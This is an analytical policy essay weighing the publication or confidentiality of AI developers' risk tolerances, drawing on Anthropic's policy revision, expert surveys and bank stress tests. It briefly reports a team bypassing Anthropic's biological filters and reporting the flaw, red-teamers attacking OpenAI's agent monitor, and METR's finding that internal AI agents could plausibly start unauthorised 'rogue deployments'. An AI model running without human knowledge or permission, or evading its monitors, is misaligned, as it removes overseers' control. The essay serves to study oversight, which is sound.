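If a company published its risk tolerance, outsiders would know that it had one. Supporters of publication argue that people exposed to a risk are entitled to know how much of it a company has accepted on their behalf, and that executives would find a public limit harder to drop. They also expect outsiders to compare companies' limits and find mistakes in them. Most of these supporters discuss thresholds or transparency in general, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a figure for acceptable risk.

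### What people exposed to the risk are owed

Newman, Raman and other AI security researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025) that private companies should not decide alone what is safe enough when the dangers threaten everyone. They conclude that governments, academics and civil society should help to set the thresholds.

Releasing an AI model exposes people to risks they never agreed to. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still die in an epidemic started with a chatbot's help. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on others owes them an account of it. An AI company should therefore tell people its risk tolerance, because that is the amount of risk it has decided they will bear.

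The first premise has some expert support. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies to be the most responsible for addressing them. In their judgement, 18 of 24 kinds of risk have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. Their examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, though the second is a much lower bar. The public cannot tell from these figures whether developers think the experts are wrong, or agree with them and have decided to go ahead anyway. A published tolerance would help to answer that.

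One objection is that telling people about a risk does not mean they have consented to it. A patient who hears the risks of an operation can refuse it, but someone who learns that a developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people cannot decline her share of that risk.

This is true, but the argument doesn't depend on consent. People who know the figure can ask their legislators for a stricter one, compare it with what other industries accept, or refuse to work for the company. These options are much weaker than a right to refuse the risk, but people need to know the figure to use them.

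A harder challenge is that people usually rely on governments to examine risks for them, and a company could tell a government its tolerance in confidence. That might be enough for the government's own citizens, but not for people in other countries, who would suffer from the same epidemic and whose governments may never learn the tolerance. The entitlement argument therefore supports publishing the tolerance and the reasons for it. It gives much less support to publishing laboratory results, because people don't need them to learn how much risk a company has accepted.

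### A limit that is harder to abandon

The second argument is that companies are more likely to keep to a limit they have published. A developer may choose a limit sincerely and later find that keeping to it would delay a valuable model. If only a few executives know the limit, they can relax it in a meeting. Publishing it gives them a reason to keep to it, because they would have to explain any change to employees, customers and regulators.

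Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that one of the original purposes of safety frameworks was to use public commitments to motivate companies to meet safety standards. He thought companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly associated with safety. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy as an employee.

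He believes it worked at least once. Anthropic made its models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their restrictions, on requests related to chemical and biological weapons. That took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy. He also says that when colleagues consider loosening a filter, somebody often points out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update to its report on safeguards. This is an insider's account of his own project, but it describes the mechanism that the argument predicts.

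Legal exposure might push companies the other way. If a regulator or court could hold a published limit against a company, its lawyers have a reason to prefer a lax or vague one. The evidence is indirect. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. According to thezvi's summary, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin says this framework is weaker than the main policy and does not bind the company at all when it uses models internally. A company worried about liability might well divide its promises this way, but Anthropic says it separated the documents to keep its main policy focused on the most important measures against catastrophic risk.

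Supporters of publication can reply that readers can still challenge a vague public limit, for example by asking what "significantly" means, while a secret tolerance could be just as lax without anyone knowing. Legal exposure also helps deter companies from breaking their promises. Still, the objection suggests that companies free to choose how they state their limits will tend to use words rather than numbers, as they have so far.

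### What happened to Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision is the best available test of the argument, but an imperfect one because the limit was never a number. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic described a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risk "below acceptable levels", without defining "acceptable".

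| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall promise | No training or deployment of such models unless risk stays below acceptable levels | Recommendations for the whole industry, with a narrower set of plans for Anthropic itself |
| Models that could dramatically speed up AI research | At minimum, security that protects the model from theft by states | Similar security recommended for the industry; Anthropic promises ambitious security research, internal monitoring and reports |
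| Models that could replace an entry-level researcher | A written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Kept or improved, whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Key materials on tests and deployment | Regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while careless ones carried on, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Futurism reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

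Karnofsky adds reasons that have more to do with the limit itself. The old policy would soon have required security against state-backed thieves. He thinks Anthropic could have achieved this only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed the relevant threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed it, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

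Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot convince anyone that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused alone in that position would look alarmist and would mostly encourage its competitors.

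The pressure on risk assessments is the most troubling of these points because it bears out the warning from Koessler and colleagues that a limit gives companies a motive to produce low estimates. But that pressure came mainly from the costly pause attached to the limit. A secret limit with the same consequence would create much of the same pressure, so this is a better argument against automatic pauses than against publication.

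Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that the promise had also misled people outside the company. Some had made plans assuming that a leading developer could stop China from stealing its models, because Anthropic had committed to that level of security.

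Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments Habryka quoted, answered that he had only been describing the policy, and that it did state clear conditions for a pause. In the same discussion, Habryka objected that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for seeming to have bound itself, but points out that the policy always allowed for revision.

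GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund think that Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped its promise to pause. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and on balance they prefer honesty to a promise it would not keep.

Publication did not prevent the change. It may have delayed it, since Karnofsky began pushing for the revision in February 2025 and needed a year to complete it, but his account does not show how much of the delay came from fear of public criticism and how much from ordinary internal disagreement. Publication did let outsiders see the change. Readers pointed out unclear wording, and five weeks later Anthropic issued version 3.1, which clarified two passages and stated more plainly that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Months afterwards, Calvin included the revision in a list of criticisms,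 and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in public. According to thezvi, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic did not restore the old promise after the criticism, and it kept its appendix on competitors in the July 2026 version.

Two smaller revisions attracted less attention. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. On 14 May 2025, it amended a footnote so that its next security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The standard had previously excluded only insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It logged both changes publicly, but few people read footnotes,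 and a public log deters a company only if people read it and object.

### Permission to relax when rivals do

Some frameworks include advance notice that the limit may change. METR's original 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested a clause that would let a developer continue to build more capable models if it believed its competitors were creating unacceptable risks, but only after it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

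Anthropic broadened the conditions under which it could loosen its own restrictions over time. According to GovAI, the first version of its policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3 begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic promises to strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead, whereas earlier versions began with strict safeguards that it might lower if competitors were careless.

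OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains a similar clause with more conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote more loosely in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

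Such a clause can greatly change the meaning of a published tolerance. In the worked example from the first section, a developer had to remove 99.5% of the added risk to stay within its tolerance. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards remove only 80%. The developer could weaken its safeguards to remove only 81% and still be more protective than the rival, but the remaining risk from its model would be 38 times the original tolerance. To satisfy OpenAI's other main condition, the developer would argue that attackers could use the rival's model anyway, so the total risk hardly changes. A third company could then make the same argument by pointing to the first two.

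The promise to acknowledge an adjustment is the part that relies on publicity. METR's clause relied on it too, since a developer's admission that its work was unsafe was supposed to cause alarm. Karnofsky now expects that in present conditions nobody would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn they can scrap their commitments as soon as those commitments become inconvenient. If he is right, public acknowledgement will restrain companies only when a regulator or another powerful body is prepared to respond to it.

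### Comparing companies

Public limits also let people compare companies. Supporters expect this to put pressure on companies with lax limits to tighten them, and to help regulators learn which limits a working business can meet. Amodei calls the first effect a "race to the top" and told Calvin, in a reply that thezvi reprints, that it is much stronger when the careful company is also at the frontier.

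After Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar in form, by GovAI's count. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require something developers already do than something nobody has tried. A regulator who saw one company operating with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would have some evidence that others could do the same. But Karnofsky acknowledges that frameworks have not led to laws that require specific ambitious safeguards or a pause in defined circumstances.

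Comparison might also lead companies to loosen their limits. Researchers at GovAI worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its new reports. Strict limits can also put a company at a commercial disadvantage. Amodei says that Anthropic's biological filters block so much legitimate research that competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models to its customers. A company that sees a rival publish a tolerance ten times looser than its own may decide that it has been giving up business for a level of safety no competitor provides.

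Secrecy would not remove this pressure, because customers can discover how restrictive a model is by using it. It would mainly hide the information from people who might push for stricter limits, such as employees, journalists and legislators. Whether comparison tightens or loosens limits therefore depends on who is paying attention and what they can do about it. A legal minimum would stop the loosening at a fixed point. Newman and colleagues propose independently set, industry-wide thresholds for a similar purpose.

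Comparing tolerances also requires common definitions. Suppose company A publishes a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year for each model, and company B publishes 1 in 1,000 a year for all its models together. If A has twenty models with separate risks, it accepts about 1 in 500 a year overall, twice as much as B, even though its published figure is ten times lower. Publishing only the headline figures could lead the public to pressure the wrong company.

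Karnofsky once expected companies to compete over the wording of their policies. He now expects that some will do good work because their employees believe in it, and that others will then try to match the parts of that work the public can see. On this view, a tolerance will put more pressure on competitors if the company also publishes a serious assessment of its own risk.

### Finding mistakes

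Publishing a risk tolerance lets people outside the company check it. A company sets its tolerance based on assumptions about attackers, safeguards and its own future abilities. Some outsiders know more about these subjects than the company's staff do, and they have less reason to favor a convenient answer. If they can see the tolerance and the reasoning behind it, they can point out errors while there is still time to correct them.

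Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* applies this argument to safety tests. Its example is a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and outside experts might have caught it, though that is speculation. The article also mentions an independent analyst who compared OpenAI's definition of "high risk" with its published tests of the o1-preview model. The analyst could not tell whether the model met the definition and doubted that OpenAI could either. Anyone making such a comparison needs to see both the limit and some of the evidence.

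Readers of version 3 of Anthropic's policy asked about a threshold defined as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, which are very different tests. It clarified that it meant the first.

Outsiders also noticed the larger mistake, promising security against states, long before Anthropic dropped the promise. Habryka says he repeatedly told employees the goal was unachievable, and that they dismissed his view. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, observed in the Transformer article that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the security it would need by 2026 if Amodei's forecasts were right. Publication allowed both men to find the problem but did not oblige anyone at Anthropic to listen to them.

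Outside critics make mistakes too. One team announced that it had bypassed Anthropic's weapons filters, using a chemical weapon as its example. Because Anthropic had published a footnote limiting its claim to biological weapons, another commenter under Karnofsky's post was able to correct the team. The team conceded the error. It said it had later bypassed the biological filters too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and had reported the flaw so that it could be fixed. That flaw was in a safeguard, and the team did not need to know Anthropic's tolerance to find it.

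The main worry about giving outsiders a number is false precision. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 sounds carefully measured, but estimates of the actual risk may be uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Readers might trust the figure too much, or argue over its exact value while ignoring the weak model behind it.

But a tolerance is a choice, not a measurement, so false precision arises only when a developer claims to be within it. Righetti's central estimate of the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, discussed in the first section, was 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. A developer with a tolerance of 2% would meet it on the central estimate but far exceed it at the top of the range. The developer should therefore say how confident it must be that the risk is below the limit. "We accept at most 2%, and we must be 95% sure" is a much stricter promise than "our best guess must be below 2%".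 Newman and colleagues likewise recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty. Outsiders can criticise such a rule, including the choice of 95%, only if the developer states it.

### What experts think about thresholds and who should set them

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 safety measures. One measure was "intolerable risk thresholds", defined as red lines for risk or capability set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards organisation. Companies would have to be ready to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed one of these lines.

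Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would effectively reduce risk, depending on which of four kinds of risk they were considering, and 97% thought it technically feasible. More than 40% included it among the ten measures they would combine, which was enough to put thresholds among the study's eight priorities. Agreement that the measure would reduce risk was higher for some others, ranging from 70% to 91% for reporting incidents and sharing security information, and from 62% to 87% for third-party audits before deployment.

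The experts' comments were more cautious than their ratings. Several thought that thresholds would suit biological or nuclear dangers better than bias or harm to democracy, for which a threshold is hard to define. Several stressed the need for outside evaluation and legally defined limits. Many doubted that companies under competitive pressure would stop when they crossed a threshold, and Anthropic's revision fifteen months later did not ease that doubt.

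The survey is weaker evidence for voluntary publication than the ratings might suggest. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, carried out well and overseen by a capable regulator. A tolerance that a company publishes voluntarily has none of these guarantees. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and only six of those who did (7.9%) worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues also did not ask respondents to weigh costs, and they caution that an expert who thinks a measure would reduce risk does not necessarily want governments to adopt it.

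The survey also did not cover whether companies should set their own limits, because its definition already gave that job to a third party. Newman and colleagues cite the survey in support of independent thresholds, and the comments do lean that way, but respondents never chose between the two arrangements. If a regulator set the limit, it would ordinarily publish it, since every developer would need to know what to comply with. A company's own tolerance would then matter to outsiders mainly where it was stricter than the law or covered a risk the law left out.

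## Arguments for keeping tolerances or their grounds confidential

A developer can accept that it should tell the public about the risk and still have reasons to withhold some details. Disclosure might help people cause harm, expose weak safeguards, give away trade secrets or speed up rivals. It might also make staff less willing to look for risks and write down what they find. Most of the evidence comes from related fields, such as biology publishing, software vulnerability disclosure and bank regulation, because few AI developers have a stated tolerance that they could withhold.

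### Helping people cause harm

The argument from information hazards assumes that some readers want to cause harm, that disclosure would give them knowledge they lack, and that it would help attackers more than defenders. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains when these assumptions are likely to hold. A biological attack usually requires several pieces of knowledge. Publishing one piece is more dangerous when few others are missing, and most dangerous when it is the hardest piece to find. The danger also depends on who the attackers are. A sophisticated state programme would probably rediscover an easy finding, but many unskilled attackers might never find it alone.

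Suppose a plot has five independent steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 2% chance of completing the fifth. The chance of completing the whole plot is 1 in 800. Information that makes one of the easier steps certain to succeed would double that chance. Information that raises the chance of completing the fifth step to 50% would multiply the original chance by 25, to 1 in 32.

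Publicity can also do damage without revealing any technique. According to Lewis and colleagues, when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful and began its own programme. They also report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish worry that researchers' ideas could similarly help states and terrorists, who may struggle to think of new methods by themselves.

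But secrecy can also do harm. In 2013, scientists who thought they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it, which left few research groups able to develop a treatment. When other laboratories later received the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

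This is a weak reason to keep a tolerance confidential. The figure contains no technique, and the idea that AI might help make biological weapons is already public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the biological thresholds of six member companies without giving instructions for making a weapon. Most of the thresholds concern significant help to people with limited expertise. Anthropic's version at the time described attackers with funding and up to a year, and compared the model's help with what those attackers could find online in 2023.

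The reasons for a tolerance are also mostly harmless to publish, unless they describe a particular route to a weapon. The argument for confidentiality applies mainly to the evidence, and only to some of it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more than usual when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In that case the test results contain less that could help an attacker, and outsiders need the details to check the claim.

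### Exposing weaknesses in safeguards

Safeguards are sometimes more effective when attackers don't know how they work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a transparency-security trade-off, in which the openness that lets people hold a company to account can also help people who want to exploit what they learn. METR accepts that the trade-off is real and compares disclosing dangerous capabilities to disclosing a newly discovered software flaw, which a responsible finder doesn't announce immediately. It adds that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection against thieves.

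The comparison with software also supports secrecy only for a limited time. Secrecy about a flaw is useful while the developer is fixing it, but if the developer never fixes it, secrecy mainly protects the developer from embarrassment. The Forum suggests withholding a specific vulnerability until the developer fixes it, or for a set period such as twelve months. A permanent ban on discussing weaknesses would also discourage people like the team in the previous section, which got past Anthropic's biological filters and reported the problem.

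Readers can learn a little about safeguards from a tolerance if they combine it with other figures. In the worked example, someone who knew the tolerance and the risk before safeguards could calculate that the safeguards must reduce the risk 200-fold. But that figure is an average across all attackers and would not show anyone which filter to attack or how. A criminal might also see that one company tolerates ten times as much cyber risk as another and try its model first, though he would learn more by trying both.

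Security is therefore a strong reason to withhold technical details of safeguards and test results that show where they fail, but a weak reason to withhold the limit the safeguards are supposed to meet. METR itself recommends that companies disclose their policies for deciding when to build larger models and how to reduce the risks. Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its framework. As Stelling and colleagues report, it promises to publish each model's risk classification while taking care to minimise information hazards.

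### Trade secrets and faster rivals

If a company had to publish methods it holds as trade secrets, competitors could copy them without paying for the research, and the company would have less reason to do such research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes trade secrets among the limits on transparency. It also observes that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. Disclosure therefore takes less work, but competitors could still copy the published methods.

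A better reply is that knowing a company's tolerance doesn't help competitors build anything. It shows them how cautious the company is, which they might use in their marketing. The way a company divides its tolerance among risks could be more revealing. If a company allots most of the total to cyber misuse, competitors might guess that it plans to focus on coding products. The reasons for a tolerance could also include revenue forecasts or release dates, but a company could remove those without hiding the rest.

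The argument about acceleration assumes that competitors would use the information to build dangerous models sooner, and that safeguards would not keep up. It does not depend on commercial interests, so a charity with no products to sell would have the same reason for secrecy. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both this reason and commercial sensitivity for redacting METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast the company's models are improving.

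When a company has both commercial and safety reasons for confidentiality, outsiders cannot tell which led to the decision. A company that would lose money by publishing is badly placed to judge how much publishing would endanger the world, so someone without that financial stake should help make the judgement.

McCandlish said that the speed of progress has important safety implications because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. That is a reason to tell the public how fast progress is, even if the company withholds the research methods behind it. The acceleration argument barely applies to a tolerance, since learning that Anthropic accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 would not help competitors train a better model.

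### Frank assessments of risk

People may be less honest about risks if they expect their words to be published. Staff might soften an alarming estimate, and managers might avoid commissioning a study whose results would be awkward to publish. Fear of legal liability would make them more reluctant. If this happened often, publication would leave the company knowing less about its own risks.

The most relevant evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. In return, they could redact or anonymise this information, and could leave the project silently before approving any of it for publication. They might have shared less without these protections, but nobody tested this.

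Under this arrangement, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. As a result, readers learned that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but less about which company was handling the danger well.

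The pressure Karnofsky felt over Anthropic's risk assessments came mainly from the threat of a pause, not from the prospect of people reading them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes another of his experiences, which is closer to an argument for publication. He worked on a report about safeguards that Anthropic wrote for its board and the public. To write it, staff had to gather information from many parts of the company, which gave them a much better view of their biggest weaknesses.

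However, METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report understated how much AI progress was accelerating, after reading that version, a private version and other internal data (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). This fits the view that companies are less frank in public, but an honest misjudgement could have produced the same result.

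The argument that confidentiality helps people speak frankly is most convincing for working drafts, early warnings and disagreements among staff. A tolerance is a decision that senior people have approved, so an employee doesn't need privacy to state it frankly. A company that had to publish its tolerance might refuse to set one, but most companies haven't set one even without that requirement.

### Four test cases

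The case for secrecy looks very different depending on what a company would disclose. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Possible disclosure | Help to attackers | Exposed safeguards | Trade secrets | Faster rivals | Less frankness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare limit: at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack killing 1,000 people | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak | Weak |
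| A threat model that names the hardest step in making a pathogen | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| A test score that triggers stronger safeguards | Weak, if the questions stay private | Weak | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| An internal forecast of the next model's abilities | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Moderate to strong | Strong |

The case for secrecy is clearest for the threat model. Naming the hardest step shows an attacker where to spend time and money, and a full account of how the AI model helps would come closer to solving that step. Secrecy also matters more when the worst outcome is more severe. Lewis and colleagues compare the botulinum case with a 2001 experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. They think the balance may favour at least limited disclosure for the toxin, where the worst case was a new weapon of terror. Disclosing the mousepox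 work needed stronger reasons, because the worst case was a vaccine-resistant smallpox that could threaten civilisation.

A company should also make this choice early, because a public argument about whether to release a dangerous finding can draw attention to it and show attackers which methods experts fear most. The company can still tell the public that it has identified a critical step in its threat model and that its tests cover that step. The Forum's reporting tiers would limit the full version to trusted contacts.

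Competitors could learn from a published forecast what the company expects to achieve, and they could learn more if the company includes its reasons. Forecasters who expect the public to read their predictions might also hedge them so much that they become useless for planning. But METR argues that the public has a right to understand what is coming so that it can prepare. For example, people who know that AI can produce realistic images of any scene can be suitably suspicious of photographs. The company could partly meet that need by announcing that it expects its next model to require stronger safeguards, without describing the research behind the model.

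The test score fits neither of these neatly. It gives attackers and competitors very little useful information, but a developer that must act when it reaches a particular score has a reason to avoid reaching it.

### When a developer games a published trigger

Bank regulators have argued about a similar problem. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs stress tests to estimate whether large banks have enough capital to absorb losses in a hypothetical crisis. In October 2025, it proposed to publish the detailed models behind these tests and to invite comments on the models and scenarios every year.

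In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Fed governor Barr (2025) objected to publishing the models. He predicted that banks would buy riskier assets wherever the models underestimated the danger, temporarily adjust their balance sheets to look safer, and hold less capital above the required minimum. He also expected them to neglect their own risk management in favour of the Fed's models, and to crowd into the same assets. He warned that the Fed could not take the details back once it had published them.

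In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, another governor, Miran (2025), supported the change because the tests had been obscure from the start and had never faced the scrutiny that disclosure would bring. The board adopted the reforms by six votes to one in September 2026, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

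It is too soon to know who was right. Barr noted that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but gave no estimate of how much. He also calculated that three of the new models would have raised projected bank capital by about $115 billion. That figure reflects less cautious assumptions in the models, so it doesn't measure the effect of publishing the models.

The parallel supports only a narrow kind of secrecy. Barr objected to publishing the test, not to publishing the minimum capital that banks must hold. The Fed had been hiding details of the test from the banks, which had a motive to game it. An AI developer that sets its own trigger already knows what it is, so hiding the trigger from everyone else does not stop the developer from gaming it.

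A developer could lower a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by leaving out training material that would raise it, or by training the model to refuse questions like those on the test. Either can be a real safety measure if it reduces the danger along with the score, but it is gaming the test if the model still has equally dangerous abilities that the test doesn't cover.

Developers can game a tolerance more simply during testing. Suppose stronger safeguards are required once a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it will score about 10%. With ten independent attempts per task, it will solve each task with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the stronger safeguards will be required. A developer that chooses the number of attempts can therefore largely choose the result.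 It can also lower the score by giving the model weaker tools or less time.

Publishing the trigger could strengthen a company's motive to game it, because customers and regulators would see when a model crossed it. Karnofsky warns that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and not its spirit. But publication also makes gaming easier to catch. If the public trigger is 60% and a company reports 59% from a single attempt, an outside researcher will know to ask what happens with ten attempts. If the trigger is secret, the researcher can't tell that 59% is close to it.

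A company can reduce the problem by publishing the trigger and the abilities it covers, while an external evaluator writes the questions and keeps them from the developer. The evaluator should choose the number of attempts and the tools, and could use several different tests, since the Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on one evaluation to decide whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. Using several tests makes the threshold harder to game, but combining the results takes more judgement.

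### When a developer changes a secret limit

A developer with a secret limit can change it after seeing the test result, which is easier than gaming the test. Suppose executives privately decide to accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and their staff then estimate that a finished model carries a risk of 1 in 4,000. The executives could strengthen the safeguards or cancel the release, but they could also raise the limit to 1 in 2,000 and announce, truthfully, that the model is within the company's tolerance. Nobody outside the company could compare the old limit with the new one. GovAI could make that comparison when Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 because Anthropic had published both its old and new limits.

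Registering the limit in advance would make the change detectable. Before training a model, or at least before testing it, the developer would give a dated copy of its limit to a third party such as an auditor or regulator. Medical researchers do something similar when they register the main outcome of a trial before they have the results. The copy should state the harm, the period, the baseline, the models covered and how confident the developer must be that the risk is below the limit. Otherwise the developer could keep the same number but change these terms.

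After the tests, the third party would compare the result with the registered limit. It could tell the public whether the developer had changed the limit, without revealing the limit itself. A developer with a good reason to revise its limit could register a new version along with the reason, and the third party would keep both. The arrangement works only if the third party keeps the limit confidential, doesn't alter the registration date and is willing to report a change publicly.

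A cryptographic commitment requires less trust. It resembles a sealed envelope that the developer gives to everyone at once, and it works as follows:

1. The developer writes down its limit, *m*, and generates a long random number, *r*.
2. It calculates *c* = H(*r*, *m*) and publishes *c*. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, a public procedure that turns any text into a string of 256 ones and zeros.
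3. Later, the developer publishes *m* and *r*. Anyone can put them through the same function and check that the result is *c*.

The developer cannot swap in a different limit later, because it would need to find another text that produces the same string. The best general method for finding two texts with matching strings takes more than 10³⁸ attempts, which is far beyond any computer. The random number keeps the limit secret. Without it, a reader could try "1 in 1,000", "1 in 10,000" and other likely limits in the function until one matched. With a 256-bit random number, the reader would have about 10⁷⁷ possibilities to try for each limit.

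The published string proves that the limit existed by the date of publication, but not that the developer chose it before seeing the results. The developer could run the tests privately, pick a limit that the model meets and then publish the string. To prevent this, the developer could publish the string before training starts, or an external evaluator could withhold the test questions until the string is published.

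A developer could also cheat by publishing several commitments, such as one string for 1 in 100, another for 1 in 1,000 and a third for 1 in 10,000, then opening whichever suits the result. A public register that allows one active commitment per model, and requires the developer to open every old one, would stop this. The developer could still refuse to open a commitment. A fixed deadline would make the refusal obvious, and a third party with a copy of the limit could release it.

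Neither method can show that the limit is reasonable, that the risk estimate is honest, or that executives used the limit in their decision. Both methods also fail if the limit is worded vaguely, since a company that commits to avoiding a "significant" increase in risk can decide later what "significant" meant. While the limit stays secret, the public cannot object to it before the release or compare it with other companies' limits.

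Publishing a bare tolerance would therefore be simpler than committing to it, and would achieve more. Commitments are better suited to information that only needs to be secret temporarily, such as a developer's forecast of its next model's abilities. The developer could commit to the forecast before training and reveal it after release. If it had to do this for every model, outsiders could see how often it underestimated its models' abilities.

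## What confidential review by outside evaluators can establish

A developer that does not publish its risk tolerance or its evidence can still show them to an outside evaluator, who then reports the findings. How much the public learns depends on what the developer asked the evaluator to do. Companies use "independent review" to mean at least four different jobs, some of which cannot show whether a model is within a tolerance.

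### Four kinds of outside review

The evaluator's most familiar job is to test a model by setting it dangerous tasks or attacking its safeguards, and to report the results. METR's *Updates* describes a test from October 2026 in which a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses.

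Tests supply only some of the numbers in a risk estimate, and measuring those takes large samples. In the worked example from the first section, the model raised each user's chance of a successful attack by 1 percentage point. Suppose novices succeed 1% of the time alone and 2% of the time with the model. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If safeguards have to stop 99.5% of attempts, an evaluator would need to see about 600 independent attempts fail in a row to be 95% confident that the safeguards meet that standard. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent. Testing a model also can't measure how many attackers there are.

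An evaluator can instead review the company's argument by reading its risk report alongside the underlying evidence and judging whether the conclusion follows. In the example, she would question the figures of 20 attackers and 10%, and might find that the safeguards leave 0.0002 attacks a year. She could compare that figure with the company's tolerance only if the company had told her its tolerance.

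Checking whether a company followed its own safety framework is different from assessing how much risk its models pose, and the two can produce different answers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A compliance check can cover a risk tolerance if the framework states one precisely enough for reviewers to tell whether the company exceeded it.

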